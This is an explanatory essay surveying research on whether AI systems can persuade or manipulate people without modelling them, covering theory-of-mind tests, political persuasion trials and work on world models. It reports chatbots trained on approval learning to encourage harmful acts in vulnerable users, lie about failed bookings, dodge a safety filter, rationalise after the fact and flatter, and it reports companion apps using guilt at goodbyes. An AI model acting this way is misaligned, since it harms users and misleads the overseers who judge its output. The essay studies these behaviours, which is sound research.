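Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 showed no evidence of planning theory of mind and persuaded people by association. But they acknowledge that o3 could have failed against the bot for other reasons. It may be poor at planning over several steps or at keeping track of who knows what. The bot also never helps a conversation along, whereas people mostly do in the text o3 learned from. GPT-4o decided whether each message contained a fact or a question, and in a check of 74 messages it missed 8 of the 34 that revealed a fact. So the bot may sometimes have ignored facts that persuaders told it.

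An earlier version of the study suggests that some of the failure came from habit. In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) tested o1-preview, an older OpenAI model, against the same kind of bot. The model won 78 per cent of the games in the shown version but did not clearly beat chance in the hidden one, mostly because it didn't ask what the bot knew and liked.

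The researchers then changed the hidden version in several ways and ran 20 games of each. Hinting that the model might ask about the bot's preferences didn't help much. But o1-preview won 60 per cent of games when they showed it a complete example of a successful game, and 80 per cent when they made it choose on every turn between asking a question and revealing a fact. It could evidently use information about the bot's mind once it was led to ask for it. Weaker models without o1-preview's step-by-step reasoning also asked more questions in these versions, but they didn't win more often.

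In one format, a model may seem unable to work out what people think, but it may do so quite well in another. This is a problem for anyone who wants to rely on such a failure for safety.

A bigger gap between these experiments and human-blind systems is that o3 learned from an enormous amount of text by and about people, and could presumably explain loss aversion. The experiments show that it can persuade someone without first working out what she thinks, but not that it could do so without information about people in general, such as which arguments they tend to find convincing. A human-blind system would lack both kinds of information.

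### Newer models

o3 is now an old model, and some newer ones do much better on related tests. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, gave models the task of producing particular beliefs in simulated characters without talking to them. For example, to make a character believe that a clock is still in the cupboard, a model could send him out of the room and then move the clock. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80 per cent of tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants.

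Each task also had a version with questions, in which the model read a story and said what the characters believed. This allows a direct comparison between what a model can do and what it can state. Among the 440 tasks that involved false beliefs, GPT-5 produced the right beliefs in 82 per cent of those where it also answered all the questions correctly. In the 102 tasks where it got at least one question wrong, it still produced the right beliefs 73 per cent of the time. So its answers revealed little about whether it would succeed. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the difference was larger, at 52 and 31 per cent. (Other tests find the opposite problem, models that describe a mental state correctly but fail to act on it.)

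The simulated characters obey every instruction and believe whatever they see, so these tasks are much easier than deceiving a person. Slater and colleagues also say that GPT-5 may have used shortcuts, and they can't explain why its answers were such a poor guide.

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models keep track of what a partner doesn't know, which the hidden version of MindGames also requires. Two copies of a model each received a profession, such as doctor or sailor, and had to pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. When only one player knew the other's profession, the sensible choice was the word that fit the profession both players knew. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always chose that word, while most of the other models, many of them small, chose it only 20 to 30 per cent of the time. When neither player knew the other's profession,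 even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless the researchers told it to think about what its partner knew.

A newer model might therefore beat the rational bot, which would remove the contrast Moore and colleagues found between failing to work out what a target thinks and succeeding at persuasion. The finding that o3 persuaded people while asking them almost nothing would still stand.

GPT-5 can persuade people too, though not everyone. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked people how much they agreed with a claim after each of GPT-5's messages. GPT-5 changed their views on general topics, such as whether social media make people stupid, and on personal decisions, such as whether to leave a job. But about half of the people whose beliefs were traced barely changed their views. The others changed theirs a lot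 early on, then gradually went part of the way back.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

Much larger trials of ordinary political argument are a useful comparison for MindGames, which is small and artificial. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no such conversation.

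Hackenburg and colleagues made chatbots more persuasive by training a second model, a version of GPT-4o, on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a given reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the program sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of Meta's open models by 2.3 points. A model small enough to run on a laptop went from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024. The average gain was only 0.6 points for commercial models that their developers had already trained extensively.

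Like AdLlama's reward model, this predictor is a tacit model trained on people's reactions. But it started out as GPT-4o, so it isn't an example of persuasion without prior information about people. The researchers also trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, but this had no significant effect.

The instructions given to the models also mattered. Hackenburg and colleagues tested eight sets, several of them based on theories of persuasion. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the instructions only told it to be as persuasive as it could. Two methods based on psychology did worse than those basic instructions: moral reframing, which fits an argument to the listener's moral values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about someone's experiences and listens without judging.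 Deep canvassing, which involves finding out what a person thinks, was thus less effective than supplying a lot of information.

The number of checkable claims in the conversations explained 44 per cent of the variation in persuasion between the experimental conditions. In MindGames, the number of facts didn't predict success, but a persuader there had only nine official facts to reveal, while GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use information.

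Other research also suggests that information is important. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports that in experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland, AI agents persuaded voters by presenting relevant facts and evidence. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) used the same information-based instructions and found that AI was more persuasive than expert humans, even though the researchers offered the humans large cash incentives and time to prepare.

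Being persuaded by evidence is usually good, but some of this evidence was false. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people, because telling a model to make up information led it to make more false claims but didn't make it significantly more persuasive.

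Still, people may respond to the number of claims and pay too little attention to their quality, and a model could exploit that weakness in judgement. In the most persuasive combinations the researchers identified, the models made about 22 claims per conversation, nearly 30 per cent of them inaccurate, and few people could check that many in nine minutes. One could test this by giving some people a reliable fact-checker during the conversation. If their views changed as much as everyone else's, it would be hard to call the influence manipulation.

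*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports a trial in which chatbots promoted sponsored products, and its results also show little sign of exploitation. People whom a chatbot had persuaded valued what they chose at least as much as people who had chosen without persuasion did. Telling the models to conceal that they were trying to persuade cut their success rate by about 20 percentage points, to 40.7 per cent.

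### Does it help to know the person?

Hackenburg and colleagues found that telling a model about the person it was trying to persuade helped only slightly. They tried three methods, which included giving models the person's initial rating and her written explanation of it, and training some models on data that included people's age, gender and politics. On average, this *personalisation* added 0.43 points, and no method added more than 1 point. If persuasion depended on working out what someone thinks, this information should have helped much more.

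This comparison probably understates how much information about a person helps a model persuade them. Even without a profile, the model could read what the person wrote and answer their objections. Conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41 and 52 per cent more persuasive than 200-word messages written by the same models. Some of that advantage may come from responding to the person, although a conversation also lasts longer and has room for more facts. The small effect of personalisation shows that a profile adds little to what a model can pick up by talking to someone.

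Other studies have found larger benefits. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes four studies by Matz and colleagues, with 1,788 people, in which messages personalised by ChatGPT were significantly more influential than generic ones. It also describes an experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which GPT-4, given personal information about the people it was trying to persuade, had 81 per cent higher odds of persuading them than humans without that information. But that figure combines the effect of the information with the difference between GPT-4 and a human, so it doesn't show how much the information alone contributed.

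*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared donation appeals that fitted the reader, appeals that fitted somebody else and generic appeals. Appeals that fitted the reader raised more money than generic ones in only one of the two studies. Appeals that fitted somebody else did worst in both. A model that tailors its messages to wrong guesses about the reader could therefore be less persuasive than one that doesn't tailor them.

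Information that people never put into words might help more than a profile. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people argue with GPT-4 Turbo while wearing a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four conversations, and the model received these measurements in two of them. People moved towards the model's position in 53 per cent of the conversations where it received the measurements and 26 per cent of those where it did not.

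This large effect may not come from reading people's reactions, because the model also received extra instructions along with the measurements. The instructions were to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone. The model also asked fewer questions in those conversations. Wei and colleagues didn't check whether it inferred anyone's feelings correctly, so it may have persuaded people just by sounding more confident. Giving the model the same instructions with another person's heart rate would help to settle this. If it persuaded people just as often, their own measurements would have given it no useful information about them.

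## What do chatbots trained on people's approval learn, and can they say it?

The chatbots in those trials had instructions to persuade. Most commercial chatbots don't, but their developers often train them on people's approval, which could teach them to influence people anyway. A chatbot might learn to flatter because people rate flattery highly, much as a feed learns to show soothing clips because they keep tired viewers watching. Unlike a feed, a chatbot can also answer questions about what it is doing.

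Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on approval from users played by other language models, then had one chatbot explain its behaviour (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). This is an early result with small models and simulated users, so it can't show how often chatbots behave this way with real people.

### Training on thumbs up and thumbs down

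The main experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been through safety training. In each round, the chatbot talked to simulated users, and a language model rated its replies from 1 to 10 as those users would. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as a thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as a thumbs down. An algorithm then made the chatbot more likely to give replies like those in the first group and less likely to give replies like those in the second. The next round used this adjusted chatbot.

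The researchers tried this in four settings.

| Setting | Situation | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A user feels tempted to do something harmful, such as gambling or stealing | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking | The booking tool returns an error that the user can't see | To lie that the booking went through, ignore the error or talk the user out of booking |
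| Advice | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users did it |
| Politics | A user's question reveals an opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then grew more extreme. The algorithm worked only from random variation in the chatbot's replies, and the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, so this did not require long-term planning. Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which was more than three times the size of the Llama model, also became more harmful.

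The simulated users approved of harmful replies because the researchers had designed them to. For example, the simulator's instructions could specify that a user "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend". In the advice setting, users who did the harmful thing had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards, which Williams and colleagues admit is unrealistic. Even with safety training, the chatbot found these strategies surprisingly quickly.

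The therapy setting fits the working definition of manipulation fairly well, since the replies influence a user through her wish for permission to do something she knows is bad for her. Lying about a booking is different because it would fool even a perfect reasoner, as would the one-sided facts in MindGames.

### Finding the users who would approve

Most people who tell a therapist about a gambling problem presumably don't want encouragement to gamble, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with only some users approving of harmful replies. Even when just 2 per cent of users approved, the chatbot learned to encourage those users and gave the rest appropriate advice.

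Notes at the start of each conversation helped the chatbot a lot by giving the user's background and character. They described exploitable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and other users as people who made their own decisions.

Some made-up ratings show how much depends on a cue like this. Suppose that exploitable users give encouragement a 9 and honest advice a 4, while everyone else gives encouragement a 2 and honest advice an 8. If *p* is the probability that a user is exploitable, encouragement earns more on average when

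9p + 2(1 − p) > 4p + 8(1 − p),

which means when *p* is above 6/11, or about 55 per cent. If 2 per cent of users are exploitable and the chatbot can't tell who they are, encouraging everybody would be a disaster for its ratings. To push *p* from 2 per cent to 55 per cent, a cue has to be about 59 times as common among exploitable users as among the others. If half of all users are exploitable, the cue needs to be only 1.2 times as common.

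Williams and colleagues worried that describing users as gullible in the notes made the exploitable ones too easy to identify, so they tried other cues in tests where half of the users were exploitable. In one version, the only relevant difference in the notes was the user's favourite colour. An exploitable user might have a lucky red armband, while a user who wasn't exploitable might have a blue stress ball. The chatbot learned to encourage the users who liked red, and did so faster than when the notes described them as gullible. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the chatbot more careful, slowing its discovery that harmful replies were rewarded.

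In another version, both kinds of user began identically, so the chatbot had to tell them apart by how the conversation went. It gave harmful replies in 75 per cent of conversations with exploitable users and 20 per cent of those with others. This ratio of nearly four to one is more than enough when half of the users are exploitable, but it is far below 59 to one. A chatbot could act only on the clearest signs, but this check gives little reason to think that it could find a rare vulnerable user without a strong cue.

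Commercial chatbots may have strong cues, though, because some of them store facts about their users between conversations.

### Safety data, filters and benchmarks

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm in two ways. First, they mixed standard safety examples into each round of training, but this did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75 per cent of the data with safety examples.

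They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot switched from one kind of deception to another. It stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead steered users away from booking, for example by suggesting that they think about other dates. The filter often missed this, although its instructions explained that users couldn't see the errors and that hiding them was deceptive. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that were left.

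The researchers then tested the trained chatbots on public benchmarks for toxic language and *sycophancy* (excessive agreement or flattery). One sycophancy benchmark follows a quiz question with a remark such as "I think the answer is" and a wrong answer, then checks whether the model agrees. Scores often barely changed, and when only 2 per cent of training users were exploitable, they didn't change at all. This makes sense, because a chatbot that misbehaves only with certain users will look fine on a benchmark that doesn't include them. Adding safety examples to the training improved chatbots' benchmark scores even where it hardly changed how they treated exploitable users.

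### What the chatbot could say about itself

To see how a chatbot would explain its behaviour, Williams and colleagues took one trained in the therapy setting, where 10 per cent of its users had been exploitable, and had it write out its reasoning before each reply, which it had not done during training. The reasoning was vague at first, so they wrote instructions they call "very extreme", which told the chatbot to keep asking itself why it had each goal until it got to the root of its motivation.

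One fictional user, Pedro, had gone three days without methamphetamine and feared losing his job because he could hardly stay awake. When the notes described him as too dependent on the chatbot, the chatbot reasoned that he needed his job and could keep it only by taking the drug, so it told him to take some. When the notes described him as willing to look at how his addiction affected his family, it reasoned that a relapse would hurt him and suggested exercise or meditation.

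In its reasoning, the chatbot nearly always presented harmful advice as good for the user. Williams and colleagues tried to make this impossible by writing notes in which thousands of doctors were certain that the drug would kill the user. The chatbot advised against the drug in only one of 20 attempts. In others, it declared the doctors wrong, or misread the notes and reasoned that the user would die without the drug. They call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning" (RL is reinforcement learning), after people's habit of finding arguments for what they already want to do.

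Yet when asked whether recommending drugs is ever excusable, the same chatbot replied that it never is, which would have reassured an examiner who asked only that question.

The chatbot could put part of its skill into words. It sometimes gave a user's dependence on its guidance as the reason for its advice, and this kind of trait did change its behaviour. In the booking setting, one of its plans was to reply "without mentioning the error", which would have alerted anyone who read it. But someone who had only its explanations could not have told the accurate parts from the excuses.

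The researchers also confronted the chatbot, which tended either to refuse to continue or to "admit" that it had tailored its advice. In one conversation, it had urged a woman called Timi to buy a handbag that cost more than her monthly rent. When an "external observer" pointed out that it had given the opposite advice to similar people with slightly different character traits, the chatbot agreed, said that Timi craved validation, and defended its approach as right for her.

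The accusation had already supplied most of the content of this apparent confession. A chatbot trained to please people might agree with almost any accusation. One could test this by accusing it of something false, such as tailoring its advice to people's jobs, and seeing whether it admits that too. The chatbot had also been told to keep looking for deeper motives, so it may have invented the worst ones in its reasoning, such as wanting control over a user's life, to satisfy the instructions.

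Later research has found similar rationalising in other settings. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint towards one option. The models often switched to that option and wrote reasoning that supported it without mentioning the hint. A program that read a model's internal activity after the model had finished reasoning detected this rationalising better than another language model that read the reasoning. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) reports that such reasoning can emerge in ordinary reinforcement learning when a model's instructions conflict with what its training rewarded.

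### Approval from real people

The best-known experiment with human judges is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of training chatbots on people's judgements. One model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and another wrote computer programs. Automatic scorers stood in for people during training because live ratings are expensive. People then judged the models' work from before and after training, without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

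For the story questions, the researchers used two scorers, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on people's general preferences between chatbot replies.

| Task and scorer | People's error rate, before → after | Wrong work that people accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
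| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, people approved of more of the work, but it was barely more likely to be correct. The story model already made up evidence before training, but afterward that evidence was more convincing and the model's arguments contradicted themselves less often. The programming model's code became harder to read. Its faulty programs had typically failed the first test that people wrote to check them, but after training they passed these tests.

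In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found a serious problem in the code behind the story results. Training had cut the stories so short that about 87 per cent of the questions couldn't be answered from what was left. The scorers didn't see the stories at all, so they could only reward arguments for sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the two scorers with full stories and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent.

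Missing text may not be the whole explanation. When the critics kept the newer model but cut the stories again, its accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as its score rose. They also didn't repeat the tests with human judges. The program-writing model's training had cut some texts short too, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of that result. Wen and colleagues defend the design in a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They argue that many companies cut long texts and that real judges often have no time to check long documents.

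The critique seems right that we can't learn much from the story experiment about how often ordinary training leads chatbots to mislead people. But the flaw makes the experiment more relevant to procedural competence, because training made the model's wrong answers more convincing to people who could read the whole story, even though the model mostly couldn't know the right answer and its scorer couldn't check it.

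The program writer is even closer to a skill without psychology. It was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. The researchers chose this reward because they had seen that people checking programs wrote only two or three simple tests. So the researchers applied the insight about people when they chose the reward, and the model only had to write code that passed.

Something similar happened with ChatGPT. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, and began withdrawing the update within days because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model had been validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.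 In an earlier statement, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, OpenAI blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback".

OpenAI's usual tests had looked good. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because the users who tried it early seemed to like it. User approval had helped make the model sycophantic, and it also helped get the model released, which is an example of outer-loop selection. However, the update combined several changes, so it isn't clear how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs ratings.

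There is better evidence that people's approval favours sycophancy in general. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. In one experiment (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a more critical one. Afterwards, those with the sycophantic chatbot were about 1 point surer than the other group, on a seven-point scale, that they had been right, and about half a point less willing to make amends. They also rated its replies 9 per cent higher, trusted it more and were keener to use it again.

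A developer who trained a chatbot on such ratings would reward it for making people less willing to apologise. Asking people a few months later whether they wished they had apologised would help settle whether this is manipulation under the working definition.

### Companion apps at the moment of goodbye

Some apps offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, and many earn more when people stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how these chatbots respond when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user in 200 short conversations on each of six apps. Across five of the apps, 37.4 per cent of replies to a goodbye used emotional manipulation, such as guilt ("You're leaving already?") or a hint that the user was about to miss something. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did this.

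These tactics keep people chatting. In an experiment with 1,161 adults, each person chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received either a neutral reply or a manipulative one based on those from the apps. After a neutral reply, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent another 0.2 messages. When the chatbot said that it wanted to tell them one more thing before they left, they stayed for an average of 98 seconds and sent another 3.6. They stayed out of curiosity rather than greater enjoyment, and other manipulative replies provoked people into answering angrily. Among the people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were polite.

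De Freitas and colleagues say they don't know whether the apps' tactics came from training on engagement, from developers' instructions or from something else. The differences between the apps don't answer the question. According to Williams and colleagues, Chai and Replika were among the few platforms publicly known to train on forms of user feedback. Yet Chai had the lowest rate of manipulation among the five apps, at 13.5 per cent, and Replika was in the middle at 31 per cent. PolyBuzz and Talkie had the highest rates, at 59 and 57 per cent.

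On those two apps and Character.ai, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters. Some characters may be clingy because somebody wrote them that way, and clingy characters may become popular because they keep people talking. This would also be outer-loop selection, and it could happen even if nobody trained a model on engagement.

### Does feedback teach psychology or only bring it out?

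Like o3 and AdLlama, these chatbots had learned from a great deal of text about people before anyone trained them on approval. That text probably included plenty of fiction in which a bad friend tells a gambler that a big win is close. Feedback might therefore teach them nothing new about people and only make them use what they had already learned.

This is probably right about much of what the therapy chatbot said. A few rounds of training on random variations is very little time to learn from scratch how to flatter a gambler, and the first encouraging replies must have come from the model as it was before this training.

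But the experiment with favourite colours doesn't fit this explanation so well. The chatbot couldn't have learned from a textbook that people who like red want a therapist to encourage their gambling. This was true only because the researchers had arranged it, so the chatbot must have learned it from feedback. Feedback seems to have taught it whom to encourage, while its earlier training supplied the words.

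Even if feedback only brings out abilities a model already has, it can make the model much more dangerous without changing what it can state. The therapy chatbot, for example, could still say that recommending drugs is never excusable. But a human-blind system would have no such abilities for feedback to bring out, so these experiments can't show that approval alone would teach it to manipulate people.

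The chatbot that learned about colours would be a good one to question. Williams and colleagues noticed that the therapy chatbot could sometimes give the right reasons for treating users differently, without being trained to. But those reasons were written in its notes, and it is easy to guess why a dependent person might be easier to exploit. There is no similar reason to single out people who like red. If the chatbot couldn't say which users welcome encouragement, but still encouraged the ones with red armbands, it would have a tacit model in the strict sense, learned entirely from approval.

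## Does skill at steering people imply a hidden model of them?

A chatbot that learns to treat people who like red differently must have picked up something about them, even if it can't say what. Some theorists go further and argue that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. If that were true of people, nothing could manipulate them without a model of them, and engineers who kept all information about people out of an AI system would have little to fear from it. The argument works for a broad ability to steer people, but a narrow trick may need almost no model.

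### The good regulator theorem

The slogan comes from the title of Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). A regulator keeps some outcome steady despite disturbances, as a thermostat keeps a room at the same temperature while the weather changes. Conant and Ashby concluded that a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be *isomorphic* with the system it regulates, which means roughly that the two have the same structure.

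They proved only that the best and simplest regulator always responds to the same disturbance in the same way. The best regulator, in their sense, makes the outcome as predictable as possible. Suppose a regulator sometimes responds to the same disturbance in two different ways. If the two responses lead to different outcomes, the outcome is less predictable than it could be. If they lead to the same outcome, one of them is unnecessary, and a simpler regulator would do without it.

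Conant and Ashby interpret this fixed pairing of disturbances with responses as a model. A video feed, for example, might show tired viewers a soothing clip and rested viewers football, but that pairing is just a policy. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) add in *General agents contain world models* that a regulator could satisfy the theorem even by responding to every disturbance in the same way. It would be odd to call that a model of anything.

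In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth wrote that the original paper on the theorem might have the most misleading title he had ever seen in mathematics. By his account, the best noise-free regulator behaves as if it first worked out the system's state and then responded to it, but it need not work out anything internally.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a different version of the idea in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*. Whenever an agent succeeds at a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having and updating beliefs about its environment. The observer doesn't have to interpret it that way, and a simpler description may be more useful. Someone could probably describe an orchid as having beliefs about wasps, but this would tell us little about what is inside the orchid.

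### What broad skill requires

More recent theorems reach stronger conclusions by considering agents that do well in many situations instead of one. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, studied agents that keep making good decisions when their environment changes. For example, a program might use the time of day to predict whether a viewer will still be watching in ten minutes, and it could do well just because she tends to watch for longer late at night. But if she starts working night shifts, the program will keep predicting well only if it can work out how the change affects her tiredness and how her tiredness affects her viewing.

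Richens and Everitt prove that an agent which copes with enough such changes must have learned an approximate causal model, meaning which things affect which and with what probabilities. They assume that

- the agent does well after any change that fixes or transforms parts of the environment independently of one another, and after any random mixture of such changes,
- the agent knows which change has occurred,
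- the best decision depends on how the environment behaves, and
- the agent's decision does not influence the environment.

Someone who could see the decisions of an agent that always decides perfectly, after every change, could work out the exact causal model of everything that affects its reward, except in a few finely balanced cases. If the agent decides slightly less well, the errors in that model grow roughly in proportion to the reward the agent loses, and the model may leave out weak causal links.

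The last assumption rules out manipulation, because manipulating a person means making a decision that influences them. So the theorem, as it stands, applies to a program that predicts people but not to one that steers them. Richens and Everitt expect that they could extend it, because they made the assumption mainly to simplify their proofs, but they haven't done so.

They also prove a converse, that a good enough causal model is all an agent needs to find good decisions for any other goal that depends on the same variables. This gives some support to Kumar and Garrabrant's worry that modelling humans is close to manipulating them.

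The theorem that Richens and colleagues published in 2025 does cover agents that influence their environment. It is about agents that can pursue many different goals, each a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals or a choice between such sequences. The agent's failure rate is δ if its chance of achieving any of these goals is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Let *p* be the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular new state. Then anyone who can set the agent goals and watch what it does can estimate every such *p*, with an error of at most

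√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The method amounts to offering the agent bets. Suppose the user from the earlier example, who is either neutral or provoked, now calms down overnight. The agent must show her an inflammatory item on ten occasions when she is neutral, and its first action must commit it to one of two goals. It achieves the first goal if at most *r* of the items provoke her, and the second if more than *r* do.

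If each item has a 20 per cent chance of provoking her, there is a 38 per cent chance that at most one of the ten will do so, and a 68 per cent chance that at most two will. A perfect agent therefore bets on "more than *r*" when *r* is 0 or 1, and on "at most *r*" when *r* is 2 or more. An observer can infer from this switch that each item's chance of provoking her is between about 16 and 26 per cent, without looking inside the agent or asking it anything about people. With 100 items instead of ten, the range shrinks to between 19.6 and 20.6 per cent. Even if the agent had a failure rate of 10 per cent, the formula would guarantee an estimate within about 4 percentage points.

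Real agents fail completely at some goals, which makes the guarantee useless. But Richens and colleagues also trained agents in a small random environment with 20 states and five actions. They could still recover the environment's probabilities from agents that failed at some goals, with a low average error.

The theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, which matters here because no program sees a person's whole state of mind. An agent that acts at random must now have a failure rate below one half, because otherwise it could toss a coin to choose between the two bets and reveal nothing.

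However, the goals in his proof are about hidden states, such as whether the user is provoked. Cifuentes points out that an agent whose goals concern only what it can observe may perform perfectly without knowing about the hidden states. A feed's reward comes from clicks and viewing times, which it can observe. A feed that could produce many different patterns of clicks might well need to predict clicks accurately, but these theorems do not show that it would need a model of anger or tiredness.

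Richens and colleagues also prove that nobody can recover the probabilities from the choices of an agent that is good only at producing immediate results. The agent's choice between two items can show which is more likely to provoke a user straight away, but not whether the chances are 2 and 1 per cent or 90 and 80 per cent. Such a system may still contain a model, as a click predictor does, but its skill alone doesn't imply one.

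### What an auditor could recover from a recommender

The original two-state recommender doesn't satisfy the theorem's assumptions, because the program can never return a provoked user to neutral. But it is simple enough that one can work out by hand how much an auditor could learn from a narrow skill.

With a discount factor of 0.9, the program stores the number 6.21 for showing an inflammatory item to a neutral user. Suppose that the auditor can read this number, and also knows that such a user clicks on 30 per cent of inflammatory items and that a provoked user is worth 8 to the program. The auditor doesn't know *q*, the chance that an inflammatory item provokes a neutral user. The stored number has to satisfy

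6.21 = 0.3 + 0.9 × (q × 8 + (1 − q) × 6.21),

which gives q = 0.321/1.611, or about 0.2. So a single stored number is enough to reveal how easily the program can provoke someone.

An auditor who could see only the program's choices would learn much less. Always showing inflammatory items is worth (0.3 + 7.2*q*)/(0.1 + 0.9*q*) to the program, and always showing moderate items to a neutral user is worth 5. If the program makes the best choice and shows her inflammatory items, the auditor could infer only that *q* is above 0.2/2.7, or about 0.074, and it could be as high as 1.

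The auditor could learn more by retraining the program with other discount factors, which is a little like giving it other goals. Inflammatory items are the better choice when *q* is above (2/3) × (1 − γ)/γ. The program shows moderate items when γ is 0.7 and inflammatory ones when it is 0.8, so *q* must lie between 0.167 and 0.286.

| What the auditor can see | What it implies about the chance of provoking her |
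|---|---|
| The stored number, with a discount factor of 0.9 | About 20 per cent |
| Choices with discount factors of 0.7 and 0.8 | Between 17 and 29 per cent |
| Choices with a discount factor of 0.9 only | More than 7.4 per cent |
| Choices or stored numbers with a discount factor of 0 | Nothing |

The program with a discount factor of 0.9 shows inflammatory items to both neutral and provoked users. An engineer could therefore reproduce its finished behaviour in a new program with one rule, "always show inflammatory items". The new program would store no numbers about users and ignore what they clicked on, but it would provoke them just as fast. This is the constant response that critics of the good regulator theorem had in mind.

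Most real systems lie somewhere between this rule and an agent that can pursue any goal. The adversaries that Dezfouli and colleagues built, for instance, lost most of their advantage when they faced a different kind of player. The behaviour of personalised assistants seems to reveal more about a hidden model of the user. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses the choices such an assistant makes for its user to recover information it has stored about her.

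### Looking for the user inside a language model

Language models have much broader skills than a feed, so one might expect them to contain models of people. Researchers often look for such models with a *linear probe*, a simple formula for estimating a fact from the language model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing text. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Researchers set the weights by training the probe on examples with known answers.

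In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained probes on Llama-2-Chat, an open model from Meta. They had language models write conversations with imaginary users of known age, gender, education and social class. On new conversations of this kind, the best probes identified the user's traits 94 to 98 per cent of the time.

*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) found that this accuracy shows very little. A simple program that counted short sequences in the conversations, without looking inside any language model, was right 92 to 98 per cent of the time. The imaginary users had been written to reveal their traits, so a probe could succeed just by picking up their wording. Garg suggests comparing every probe with a *floor*, the accuracy achievable from the surface of the text alone.

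Some probes pass this test easily. One probe could read the state of the board with 99 per cent accuracy from the activations of a network trained on moves from the board game Othello. A program given who had placed each disc, but not which discs had since changed colour, reached only 81 per cent. This is good evidence that the network keeps track of the board.

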